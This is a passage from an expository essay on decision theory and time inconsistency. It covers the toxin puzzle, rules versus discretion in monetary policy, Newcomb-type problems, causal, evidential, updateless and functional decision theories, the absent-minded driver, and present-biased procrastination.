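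She would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin can't change that. It can only make her ill, so she won't drink it. She can work this out before midnight, and if she is sure she won't drink it, she doesn't intend to. The scanner therefore detects no intention, and she doesn't get the money.

As Kavka points out, if she plans to form the intention now and drop it after midnight, she doesn't intend to drink the toxin, but at most intends to form that intention.

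Kavka's contract rules out the obvious ways round the problem. She can't give herself a separate reason to drink by promising someone else she will, agreeing to give everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she doesn't, or hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. She also can't have a hypnotist implant the intention or make herself forget the relevant facts. A promise to herself wouldn't help, because she isn't someone who takes pride in always keeping such promises. And she has no evidence that only people who go on to drink are paid, which is the kind of evidence that matters in Newcomb's problem.

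Kavka thinks of an intention as a disposition to act that is based on reasons for acting, so the agent can't intend whatever she likes, just as she can't believe whatever she likes. If an intention were a command she gave herself, she could watch the clock and give the command at midnight. Kavka also points out that her reasons for intending differ from her reasons for acting. The million dollars gives her a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but she has no reason to drink it. She therefore has to give up rational action, rational intention or some part of her own rationality, such as her correct belief that she doesn't need to drink to be paid.

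Philosophers disagree about what stops her. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, reviews several answers, including the view that only a reason for doing something can be a reason for intending to do it. But people do seem to form intentions for the sake of having them. For example, someone may choose between two options tonight simply to stop thinking about them and get on with an important task. Philosophers call such an advantage an autonomous benefit because it comes from having the intention rather than from carrying it out.

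Kavka's answer is that she can't intend to do something if she believes she will have no good reason to do it. The philosopher Alfred Mele challenged this with the case of Ted, who is under a curse that makes him drink any vial of toxin he comes across. Ted can decide only whether he drinks it intentionally, and he keeps his intentions unless he finds a reason to drop them. The billionaire's offer gives him an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin. The next day, he will have no reason to drop that intention, since he is going to drink the toxin anyway. Ted gets the million, even though he never has a good reason to drink. Mele concludes that the rest of us can't form the intention because we believe we won't even try to drink. Rudy-Hiller thinks the underlying obstacle is the belief that we will have no motive that could explain our drinking.

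A straightforward maximiser that understands its situation fails on all of these accounts, because it expects to have no good reason and no motive to drink, and it expects not to try.

Real people might do better by being less clear-headed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that many of us would be prone to fear being jinxed if we took the money and didn't drink. Someone with that fear might confidently expect to drink, and could then easily form the intention. Gauthier and McClennen think it would be rational to drink the toxin, so they think even a clear-headed person could win the money.

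### Governments that do what is best at each step

The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found the same problem in government policy. They had set out to show that policymakers could plan an economy using optimal control theory, a family of methods that includes Bellman's. With these methods, a government chooses the best policy at each date, given the current situation and the fact that it will choose the same way in future. They noticed that the results weren't the best possible, but at first they thought this was a minor problem.

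Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain. Suppose it would be best for society if nobody built houses there, but once people have built them, the best response is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. People wouldn't live on the plain if they expected the government to leave them unprotected. But they know it will protect them once the houses are there, so they build, and the government then builds the dams and levees. The government has made the best choice in the situation it faced, but the result is worse than if the plain had stayed empty. Kydland and Prescott note that a law against building there would have prevented this.

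Taxes on savings can have a similar effect, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004). Once people have saved, taxing the income from their savings can no longer discourage them from saving. A government that needs at least that much revenue will therefore take all of that income before it taxes wages. If people foresee this, they save nothing, and the government has to raise all its revenue from wages.

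Kydland and Prescott state the general problem mathematically. Let π₁, π₂ and so on be the government's policies in successive periods, and x₁, x₂ and so on the public's decisions. S measures how good the overall result is, by a fixed standard that everyone accepts. A policy is consistent if, in every period t, πₜ maximises S, given past decisions and assuming that the government will choose its future policies in the same way. A consistent policy is therefore what a sophisticated maximiser would choose, but the plan that would give the highest S may be inconsistent.

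With two periods, the public's decisions are

x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂)

x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂)

The first equation contains π₂ because people take the government's later policy into account when they make their earlier decision. When the second period comes, x₁ is in the past. A government choosing the best π₂ at that point will satisfy

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0

Here ∂S/∂π₂ is the rate at which S changes with π₂ when everything else stays the same. The second term is the effect of π₂ on S through the public's decision in the second period. If the two terms didn't add up to zero, the government could improve the result by adjusting π₂.

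The best plan for both periods has to satisfy a different condition:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The extra term is the effect of the later policy on the public's earlier decision, multiplied by the effect of that decision on S. In the flood plain example, it accounts for the houses people build because they expect dams. The two conditions agree only if the extra term is zero, either because people don't respond to the policy they expect or because their response doesn't affect S.

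### An example with inflation

Kydland and Prescott's best-known example concerns inflation. Firms and workers agree wages before they know what inflation will be. If prices then rise faster than they expected, wages are worth less in real terms, so firms hire more people and unemployment falls. Let x be inflation and e the inflation that the public expects. In convenient units, suppose that unemployment is e − x + 1. It is 1 when inflation is exactly what people expected, and lower when inflation takes them by surprise. The government dislikes both inflation and unemployment, and wants to minimise

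loss = x² + (e − x + 1)²

First, suppose that the government has discretion, meaning that it chooses x after the public has formed its expectations. It treats e as fixed, so the loss is lowest when

2x − 2(e − x + 1) = 0

which gives x = (e + 1)/2. The public knows this and expects the inflation that the government will in fact choose, so e = (e + 1)/2 and e = 1. Inflation is 1, unemployment is 1 and the loss is 2.

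Now suppose a binding rule fixes inflation in advance. The public believes the rule, so e always equals x and the loss is x² + 1. The best choice is x = 0, which leaves unemployment at 1 but lowers the loss to 1.

The difference comes from the extra term in the two-period model. When e equals x, the discretionary condition becomes 2x − 2 = 0. Under a rule, a small rise in x raises e by the same amount, which adds 2(e − x + 1), or 2, to the left-hand side, so the condition becomes 2x = 0.

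| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government surprises a trusting public | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Binding rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Discretion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The government shows restraint that nobody expected | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The government would most like to surprise the public, but it can't surprise people who know how it chooses. Once they expect inflation of 1, keeping inflation at 0 wouldn't help either, because unemployment would rise to 2.

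The same thing can happen if people know nothing about the government's reasoning. QuantEcon's *The Credibility Problem*, an online economics lecture, considers a public that expects last year's inflation to continue. In this example, if people start by expecting 0, the government chooses ½. The next year they expect ½ and it chooses ¾. The year after that it chooses ⅞, and inflation keeps rising towards 1.

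Caring more about unemployment makes the result worse. If the government gives the unemployment term a weight of w, inflation under discretion is w, but unemployment remains at 1. A government with w = 2 therefore gets twice as much inflation as one with w = 1, with the same unemployment. An official who didn't care about unemployment at all would choose zero inflation, so a society with w = 1 could halve its loss by handing the decision to such an official. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed a milder version, an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than most citizens do. Miller and Yuan (2005), in *Consistent Targets and Optimal Monetary Policy*, analyse Kydland and Prescott's original example, in which the loss rises in proportion to unemployment rather than to its square. They find that the best central banker in that case would care only about inflation.

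These examples leave out unexpected events. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that a simple fixed rule can prevent a government from responding to a shock, and that the damage may outweigh the benefit of lower inflation.

### Why foresight isn't the missing ingredient

Kydland and Prescott say that the poor result is "not due to myopia", because the policymaker considers the effect of each decision on the entire future. The result is poor because expectations of future policy affect what people decide today, and nothing makes future policymakers take that effect into account, since people have already made those decisions by the time the policymakers choose.

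The outcome therefore depends on the order of events. *Time-Consistent Policy* (1988), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, shows this in a slightly different model. If the government acts before workers and firms agree wages, it chooses zero inflation and has no reason to change its mind. If wages come first, inflation is higher, output is the same, and both sides are worse off.

Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, explains why the result surprised economists so much. Bad outcomes are easy to understand when a government is greedy or citizens want conflicting things, but in Kydland and Prescott's examples the government wants only what is best for its citizens, who all have the same tastes and opportunities. She adds, however, that this harmony is partly an illusion, because people with similar interests may not act as a team. On the flood plain, for example,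 each household wants protection for its own home, and everyone shares the cost. The loss therefore depends on both the public's failure to act together and the government's inability to bind itself.

It is less clear how much real inflation the model explains. The Academy thinks the model helps explain why many countries were stuck with high inflation in the 1970s even though their governments kept promising to reduce it. It also cites studies in which independent central banks seemed to bring lower inflation without higher average unemployment. Stokey thinks many of the biggest policy mistakes came from incompetence or pressure from interest groups instead. Kydland and Prescott acknowledged that economists were still debating whether the public's forecasts are rational, but their argument requires only that people can partly predict what the government will do.

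### Trust, intentions and expectations

In all three cases, something that matters to the agent is settled before its final choice, based on what that choice will be. When it finally chooses, the agent is right to think that its choice cannot change what has already happened. But because it reasons this way, and others can tell that it does, it has already lost the better outcome.

| | Harvest | Toxin | Inflation |
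|---|---|---|---|
| What is settled first | Whether the neighbour helps | Whether the scanner finds the intention | What inflation the public expects |
| Best for the agent | Take the help and give none (10) | Get the money and don't drink | Surprise the public (loss of ½) |
| Second best | Help each other (8) | Get the money and drink | Keep to zero inflation (loss of 1) |
| What a known maximiser gets | Harvest alone (5) | No money and no illness | Inflation of 1 (loss of 2) |

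The farmer needs another person's trust, so a better liar could have got the help. Lying to the billionaire wouldn't work, because he pays for the intention and has a scanner to check it. The government doesn't have to convince any particular person, and it may not need to say anything, because people can work out its policy from its aims.

The cases also differ in who benefits if the agent does what it would rather not do. The neighbour gains if the farmer helps him, so someone might argue that the farmer owes him that help. Nobody gains from drinking the toxin, so that case is a purer test of whether a past intention can give someone a reason to act. Zero inflation benefits the whole public, but the people who announce the policy may not be the ones who have to carry it out, so the government's failure is less clearly a case of one agent doing badly by its own standards.

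Repetition can help a maximiser, because breaking its word now increases its losses later. Suppose the government in the example chooses inflation every year, and the public expects inflation of 0 until the government breaks its word, then 1 in every later year. A surprise would reduce this year's loss by ½ but add 1 to the loss in every later year. Even a government that gave each year half the weight of the previous one would keep inflation at 0. QuantEcon warns that repetition also allows many other outcomes, some worse than permanent discretion.

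The public also has to be able to see whether the government has kept its word. Stokey discusses a model by Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe in which a central bank can control either the exchange rate, which the public can observe, or money supply growth, which it can't. If the bank can bind itself, it picks whichever gives it better control of inflation, but if it can't, it may choose the exchange rate even when this gives it somewhat less control, because people can check what it is doing.

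Reputation might not help the farmer even if he stayed for another ten years, as long as both men knew when he was leaving. In the final year he would have no reason to return the neighbour's help, so the neighbour wouldn't give any. Nothing the farmer did in the ninth year could change that, so he would have no reason to return help then either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so he would harvest alone from the start.

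## What if its choice has been predicted, or it cannot tell where it is?

The backward proof also assumes that no prediction of the agent's choice has already fixed the payoffs, and that the agent remembers what it has done and knows where it is in the tree. This section drops these last two assumptions. When either fails, people who agree that an agent should take the best option at every step can still disagree about which option that is. Unlike the billionaire in the toxin puzzle, who paid for an intention, the predictor in the cases below responds to the choice itself.

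### Two ways to calculate what is best

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent can take a closed box, or both the closed box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers what its choice will cause. It can't change what is in the closed box, and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever is there, so it takes both. An agent that follows evidential decision theory considers how much money it could expect given each choice. It takes only the closed box, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there and is worth $900,000 on average, compared with $101,000 for taking both. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026)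 still presents the problem as a conflict between these two lines of reasoning.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, writes the two rules in a form that isolates the difference. Let K₁, K₂ and so on be the possible circumstances that the agent can't affect, such as a full or an empty box, and let u(A, K) be the utility of choosing A in circumstance K. The value of A is then

Causal: P(K₁)u(A, K₁) + P(K₂)u(A, K₂) + …

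Evidential: P(K₁ | A)u(A, K₁) + P(K₂ | A)u(A, K₂) + …

where P(K₁ | A) is the probability of K₁ given that the agent chooses A. The formulas agree unless the choice is evidence about something the agent can't affect. An agent that follows either rule is a straightforward maximiser.

Causal and evidential agents also both abandon plans. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) that a causal agent would pay to commit itself to taking one box if it could do so before the predictor examined it. Without that commitment, it later takes both. An evidential agent has the same trouble if both boxes are transparent. In the version in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), the predictor supplies the million only if she expects the agent to take one box after seeing the money there. Once an evidential agent can see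 the million, its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents, so it would take both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so she does not supply the million.

Oesterheld and Conitzer don't think these reversals count strongly against either theory. Between the plan and the choice, the causal agent loses its influence over the contents, and the evidential agent learns what they are. It would be more serious if an agent gave away money it could simply have kept, and critics have accused both kinds of agent of doing so.

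### How a causal agent can lose money

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's adversarial offer, a seller offers two boxes, B₁ and B₂, for $1 each. A buyer can buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right.

Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities the buyer gives, before he chooses, to her having predicted that he would buy nothing, B₁ or B₂. There is money in B₁ if she predicted nothing or B₂, and money in B₂ if she predicted nothing or B₁. So

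P(money in B₁) + P(money in B₂) = (p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

The total is at least 1, so at least one box has a 50% chance or better of containing $3. A causal agent expects to gain at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box, so he buys. But whichever box he buys, there was a 75% chance that the seller predicted his choice and left that box empty. On average he loses $0.25 (¼ × $3 − $1 = −$0.25), and he will agree with that figure as soon as he has paid. An evidential agent takes the chance of finding $3 to be 25% before he chooses, so he buys nothing.

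A second version makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes on Tuesday, so he treats his own purchase as an event to forecast. He knows he will buy a box and expects to lose $0.25 by doing so, so he pays the $0.20. This plan is dominated, because he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

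His calculation changes between Monday and Tuesday because he goes from forecasting his choice to making it, and a causal agent uses different probabilities for each. The boxes are already full or empty on Monday, and nothing that happens between the two days explains the change. An evidential agent who expected to become a causal one by Tuesday would also pay on Monday, so the problem comes from the decision rule he will use on Tuesday.

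Arif Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* describes a similar case, in which a causal agent choosing between two boxes turns down a free $1,000 that comes with a five-minute wait, and ends up $1,000 poorer and no better off in any other way. Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* discusses another, from J. Dmitri Gallow, with three boxes in a circle. The agent takes one and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a debt of $100 in the one before it. If the agent expects to keep its box, the next one holds $100 more. If it expects to swap, its present box holds the debt and the next one holds nothing, so the next one is again $100 better. A causal agent therefore always pays to swap, and ends up with an empty box that it could have chosen at the start without paying.

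### Can a causal agent avoid the loss?

The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection that nobody can predict a causal agent well enough. If she were right 51% of the time, she could put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer would still value one of them at a cent or more above its price, and would lose about a cent on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds, so people are predictable enough for this. They also consider a buyer that is a computer program, which the seller can predict perfectly if she has its code and it uses no randomness.

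The buyer could toss a coin to pick a box. If the seller couldn't predict the result, he would have an even chance of finding $3 and would make $0.50 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the seller might empty both boxes if she saw him toss the coin. A causal agent who knew that tossing the coin would cause a loss would pick a box deliberately and be exploitable again.

Schwarz thinks a causal agent shouldn't buy in the first place. On his version of the theory, an option is rational only if it still looks best when the agent is about to take it. When the buyer is about to take B₁, he should think B₁ is probably empty and B₂ is better. When he is about to buy nothing, he should think both boxes are probably full. No choice passes this test, so he should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, the buyer can expect a profit and has no reason to pay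 on Monday. If she can foresee it, he has no stable state to reach. Schwarz suggests that buying nothing may then be the better choice, or that rationality may neither allow nor forbid any of the options. The theory thus avoids recommending a loss, but only by leaving the buyer without advice when he has to decide.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest another repair, in which the buyer has no single set of probabilities for the boxes and judges each purchase by the least favourable probabilities he takes seriously. He would then buy nothing, but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) leaves open whether anyone could set up the adversarial offer.

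### How an evidential agent can lose money

Wells changes Newcomb's problem so that the agent can look inside the closed box for free, but must pay a fee to choose without looking. An evidential agent knows that it will take both boxes if it looks and only the closed box if it doesn't, and that agents who take both usually find the closed box empty. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, it would pay up to $799,000 not to look. But even after paying a large fee, it is richer on average than a causal agent. Wells therefore tried to find a case in which nobody could say that the predictor had given one type of agent better boxes.

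In his case, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent gets the box either way, but can take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. After the coin toss, a predictor predicts whether the agent will pay for the box, then turns a light on or off. If the box holds the cheque and she expects the agent to take it for free, she turns the light on. If it holds the bill and she expects the agent to pay for the box, she turns the light off. Otherwise, she tosses another coin to decide. The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay a $2,000 fee to choose without looking.

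Suppose the predictor never makes a mistake. The table gives the values that an evidential agent calculates.

| What the agent has seen | Take the box for free | Pay $3,000 for the box |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | $1,000 | −$2,000 |
| The light is on | $2,667 | $3,000 |
| The light is off | −$4,000 | −$3,667 |

For example, if the light is on and the agent pays, the predictor must have expected it to pay. She would have turned the light off if the box held the bill, so the box must hold the cheque, and the agent makes $3,000. If the agent takes the box for free instead, there is a one in three chance that it holds the bill.

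Once the agent sees the light, it will pay for the box whether the light is on or off. Before looking, it hopes it won't pay for the box, because at that point it values doing so at −$2,000. It therefore pays the $2,000 fee to avoid seeing the light, then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks at the light, ignores it and takes the box for free, making $1,000 on average. The evidential agent could have done the same, and would have been $2,000 better off whichever way the coin landed.

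Paying can look better after either colour and worse beforehand because the choice is also evidence about the light. An agent that will pay has only a one in four chance of seeing it on, while one that will take the box for free has a three in four chance. The averages are

Paying: ¼ × 3,000 + ¾ × (−3,667) = −2,000

Taking it for free: ¾ × 2,667 + ¼ × (−4,000) = 1,000

The backward proof doesn't apply here, because it holds such odds fixed.

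One reply is that the evidential agent loses only because it can't bind itself. Arntzenius and colleagues defended Eve in the same way when she took the whole apple. Wells answers that the causal agent can't bind itself either but still does better, so this inability can't explain the difference between them.

Ahmed replied in *Equal opportunities in newcomb's problem and elsewhere* that Wells hasn't described a single decision problem in which his claim holds. Ahmed finds four possible problems in the example and argues that evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents in each. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, explains part of the objection, which is that the two agents begin with different beliefs about what they will do later and so aren't in the same situation when they decide about the fee. Weatherson thinks this reasoning would also rule out comparing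 the agents' winnings in Newcomb's problem, because they have different beliefs about the closed box, yet evidential theorists are happy to make that comparison.

Weatherson adds a game that avoids Ahmed's complaint. A player sees a coin toss and announces "up" or "down", and an opponent who has predicted the player's plan then guesses how the coin landed. Every sensible player says "up" after heads. After tails, an evidential agent says "down", which it values at 44, compared with 34 for "up". But its announcement then reveals how the coin landed, so it gets only 40 after heads and averages 42. A causal agent of the kind Gallow favours says "up" both times, so its announcement doesn't help the opponent, who sometimes guesses tails after heads. That pays the player 400 and brings its average to 127. If that prize were below 60, the evidential agent would do better, although the prize doesn't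 affect what either agent says after tails. Weatherson concludes that comparing average payoffs is a poor way to choose between the two theories.

### Paying for a prize that can no longer come

In counterfactual mugging, a reliable and honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicted that the agent would have paid after tails. Causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay. In the version in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), the predictor is superintelligent and can read the agent's source code.

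If the predictor is always right, a policy of paying is worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950

before the toss, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But suppose the agent has now seen tails. Paying won't bring it the $10,000, and it can't be good news about a prize that depended on heads. It can only cost $100. The agent refuses, and the predictor, who foresaw this, would have given it nothing after heads.

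She doesn't have to be nearly that reliable. If she is right with probability q, the expected value beforehand is 5,000q − 50 for paying and 5,000(1 − q) for refusing, so paying is the better policy whenever q is above 0.505.

An agent that refuses to pay hasn't carried out a dominated plan. After tails, it is $100 better off than if it had paid, so it can defend its choice in a way the buyer who paid $0.20 cannot. But it would have accepted the gamble in advance, and its ranking of outcomes hasn't changed since, which counts against refusing. Machina's argument about risks already borne would support paying, because the agent took its chance of the prize when the predictor tossed the coin. Like Machina's defence of Rory, this argument gives up separability.

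The answer depends on what the agent may treat as settled. Ahmed argues that we should judge what is foreseeable by the agent's evidence when it acts. An agent that can see there is no million in a transparent box therefore doesn't foreseeably lose a million by taking both boxes. Schwarz accepts that this follows from the definition, but asks why we should judge a decision rule by that standard.

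### The absent-minded driver

A driver in a bar is planning his way home. The second motorway exit leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and if he misses both he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the case to show that a plan can seem wrong as soon as the agent starts to carry it out, even though the agent's preferences haven't changed and it has learned nothing unexpected.

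Suppose first that he can't choose at random. He must do the same thing at both junctions, so he can't get home, and his best plan is to keep driving and get 1. But when he reaches a junction, he thinks it is equally likely to be either one, so leaving the motorway seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4, or 2. If he acts on this, he leaves at the first junction and gets 0. He might also reason that, since he is the sort of driver who leaves, he can't have passed a junction already, so he should keep going. But if he is the sort who keeps going, he could be at either junction, and leaving seems better again.

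Now let him continue with probability p at each junction. Before he sets out, the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

which is highest when p is 2/3, at 4/3. At a junction, let α (alpha) be the probability that it is the first. If he reconsiders p there, he gets

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

The best p is now (7α − 3)/(6α). Under his plan he always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two times in three, so α is 1/(1 + 2/3), or 0.6, and the best p is 1/3. Continuing with probability 1/3 seems to be worth 9/5, compared with 8/5 for keeping to the plan. But if he continued with probability 1/3 at both junctions, his trip would be worth 1 on average instead of 4/3.

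Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that there is no inconsistency, because the driver can decide only what he does at his current junction. The calculation above lets him change what he does at both junctions, but keeps the probability that he has already passed one at the level set by his old plan.

Let b be the probability of continuing here, and c the probability of continuing at the other junction. His expected payoff is

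(4b + 4c − 6bc)/(1 + c)

The terms containing b add up to b(4 − 6c). If c is below 2/3, he should continue with certainty, and if it is above 2/3, he should leave with certainty. If c is exactly 2/3, he has no reason to do anything different here. The plan he made in the bar is therefore the only one he can follow at both junctions without wanting to depart from it. Rabinowicz's *Remarks on the absentminded driver* also concludes that the danger of his abandoning the plan is only apparent.

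| How the driver decides | Probability of continuing | Average value if he does this at both junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Plans in the bar | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Changes both junctions but keeps α at 0.6 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Repeats that review until the answer stops changing | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Treats his choice here as evidence of his choice at the other junction | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Changes only this junction | 2/3 | 1.33 |

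Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, were not convinced. They asked what "mysterious psychic process" would make the driver treat a change of mind as a single event when he will face identical circumstances at the next junction. They also thought the puzzle was strongest when he can't randomise. In that case Aumann and colleagues' test has no solution, because a driver who expects to continue should leave, and one who expects to leave should continue.

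Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, raises another problem. When c is 2/3, every choice at this junction has the same value. The driver has no reason to continue with probability 2/3 rather than any other, so it's hard to see how he could be sure that he will do so elsewhere. Schwarz prefers to change the probabilities. The usual calculation gives extra weight to a trip that reaches both junctions, because the driver wonders where he is twice on that trip. If the driver instead keeps the trip's original probability and divides it between the two junctions, the value of each p is 4p − 3p², as it was in the bar.

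A bad plan can also pass the one-junction test. Suppose the payoffs are instead 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the motel. A driver who expects to leave at every junction should leave at this one, because if he continued, he would leave at the next and get 0. His plan passes the test but gets him 1, while continuing throughout would get him 2. The best plan always passes too. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) finds a similar result for negotiations in which one negotiator has lost track of how long they have lasted. The response that is best for her as an advance plan is also best whenever she has to answer.

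### Rules for choosing whole policies

Some theorists conclude that an agent should choose a whole policy rather than evaluate its options one at a time. Under updateless decision theory, the agent works out which policy would have looked best before it made any observations, and follows it. The absent-minded driver uses the calculation he made in the bar and never needs to know how likely he is to be at the first junction. The online guide *absent minded driver dilemma* adds that it would be strange if the reasonable choice at a junction differed from the best policy.

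Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed a related rule in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). The agent treats its decision procedure as something like a mathematical function that others may also calculate, and asks what would follow from each answer the function could give. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem has worked out the same function, a different answer would have meant different contents in the closed box, so the agent takes only that box. The rule differs from evidential theory when a choice is evidence of something that doesn't depend on the function's answer. Suppose that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Deciding to smoke may be evidence of the lesion, but the lesion doesn't result from anyone predicting that decision, so a functional agent who enjoys smoking will smoke.

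| Choice | Causal agent | Evidential agent | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes | Takes one | Takes one |
| Newcomb's problem after seeing the million | Takes both | Takes both | Takes one |
| The adversarial offer | Buys a box | Buys nothing | Buys nothing |
| Counterfactual mugging after tails | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

These rules interest people partly because of artificial agents. Oesterheld and Conitzer want a theory that gives good advice to agents whose behaviour is predictable because a program determines it. The online post *the absent minded driver* suggests that Aumann and colleagues may have overlooked the updateless answer because they were thinking about humans, whereas an AI could modify itself to follow any decision theory.

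An agent can also apply causal reasoning to whole plans, as the philosopher Gerard Rothfus has proposed. Oesterheld and Conitzer examine a theory of this kind, under which the agent does on Tuesday what it would have bound itself to do on Monday. The agent now compares four plans, one of which is paying to cancel the sale. Refusing both offers leaves it $0.20 better off than paying to cancel, whatever is in the boxes, so it avoids the certain loss. But the seller had already filled the boxes by Monday, so the agent still expects to profit from a plan to buy one, and it still loses $0.25 on average.

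This theory also has to specify when the plan begins. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On Thursday, a causal agent would want to commit to taking one box, because the commitment would affect the scan. If the plan begins with Thursday's decision, the agent should therefore take one box on Saturday, but without that decision it should take both. Oesterheld and Conitzer think many causal theorists would find this unacceptable. They also ask what happens if the buyer's wife decides on Monday whether to cancel the sale. The couple share a bank account, beliefs and a decision theory, but it isn't clear whether his plan should include her choice.

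In functional theory, it can be unclear what counts as calculating the agent's function. *When to take one box, when to take two* considers a predictor who puts people into categories and relies on how earlier participants in each category behaved, without modelling the agent's reasoning at all. Perhaps the agent should still imagine those participants choosing differently along with it, since they had decision procedures too, but it's unclear whether the theory requires this. The theory's advice is clearest when the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts, which is also the least realistic case.

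Predictors who make mistakes raise another difficulty. In Wells's version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent gets a free look inside the box, an agent that always takes one box will occasionally see that it is empty and still leave the $1,000 behind. Wells thinks everyone agrees that this is a mistake. The policy still earns $900,000 on average if the predictor is right 90% of the time. A defender of choosing by policy has to say the agent should leave the $1,000 even when it can see it will get nothing in return. Schwarz rejects functional theory more directly, because he thinks taking both boxes is rational even though people who do so usually leave with less.

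The best policy may also be very hard to find. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) shows that, for agents with faulty memories, deciding whether some policy reaches a given value or every policy falls short of it by a set margin is NP-complete. No known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly. It is easier to search for a policy that the agent couldn't improve by departing from it once, which is essentially the test that Aumann and colleagues applied to the driver. But this search may stop at a plan like taking the first exit for 1 when the motel was worth 2.

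## Does looking ahead solve the problem?

Strotz saw two ways for a maximiser to deal with its own unreliability. It can bind itself through precommitment, or it can use consistent planning, his name for sophisticated choice. With either strategy, the agent still takes the best option at every step. For example, Ulysses is maximising when he asks to be tied up, and he would still be maximising if he later tried to untie the ropes.

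Strotz used the first strategy himself. He took his annual salary over twelve months rather than nine, giving up interest he could have used. He saw the same motive in people who join the army, and in Christmas clubs, savings schemes that limit withdrawals and pay little interest. He thought the real puzzle was why people don't bind themselves more often. His explanation was that people don't know exactly what they will want or what opportunities will come up, so they will also give something up to keep their options open.

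### A game between selves

To plan consistently, an agent has to predict its next choice, which will depend on what it then predicts about the one after. Economists therefore treat the agent at each choice point as a separate player that has its own ranking and controls only its own move. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, describe a consistent plan as an equilibrium of this game, meaning that no player wants to depart from it. In a finite tree, the agent can find the equilibrium by reasoning back from the end. For present-biased agents, this gives exactly one plan, apart from ties, according to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025).

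If the agent's ranking of outcomes never changes, its earlier and later selves share the same goal. If the ranking does change, each self chooses by its own ranking and can influence later selves only through the situation it leaves them in. The selves are then like players who want different things, and the equilibrium they reach can be bad for all of them.

### Four Saturdays

In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) show that foresight can help or hurt the same agent, depending on whether it faces a chore or a treat. In their example of a treat, a cinema shows a mediocre film this Saturday, a good one next Saturday, a great one the week after, and one with Johnny Depp in the fourth week. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to the agent, who counts anything in the future at half its value.

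Suppose first that the agent has to write a report on one of the four Saturdays and will miss that week's film. The benefit of the report comes later and is the same whenever the agent writes it, so the choice depends only on which film the agent would miss. An agent without present bias would write the report in the first week and miss a film worth 3.

A naive agent compares losing 3 now with losing 5 next week, which feels like 2.5, and puts the report off. It does the same in the second week, when it compares 5 with 4, and in the third, when it compares 8 with 6.5. In the fourth week it has no choice and loses 13.

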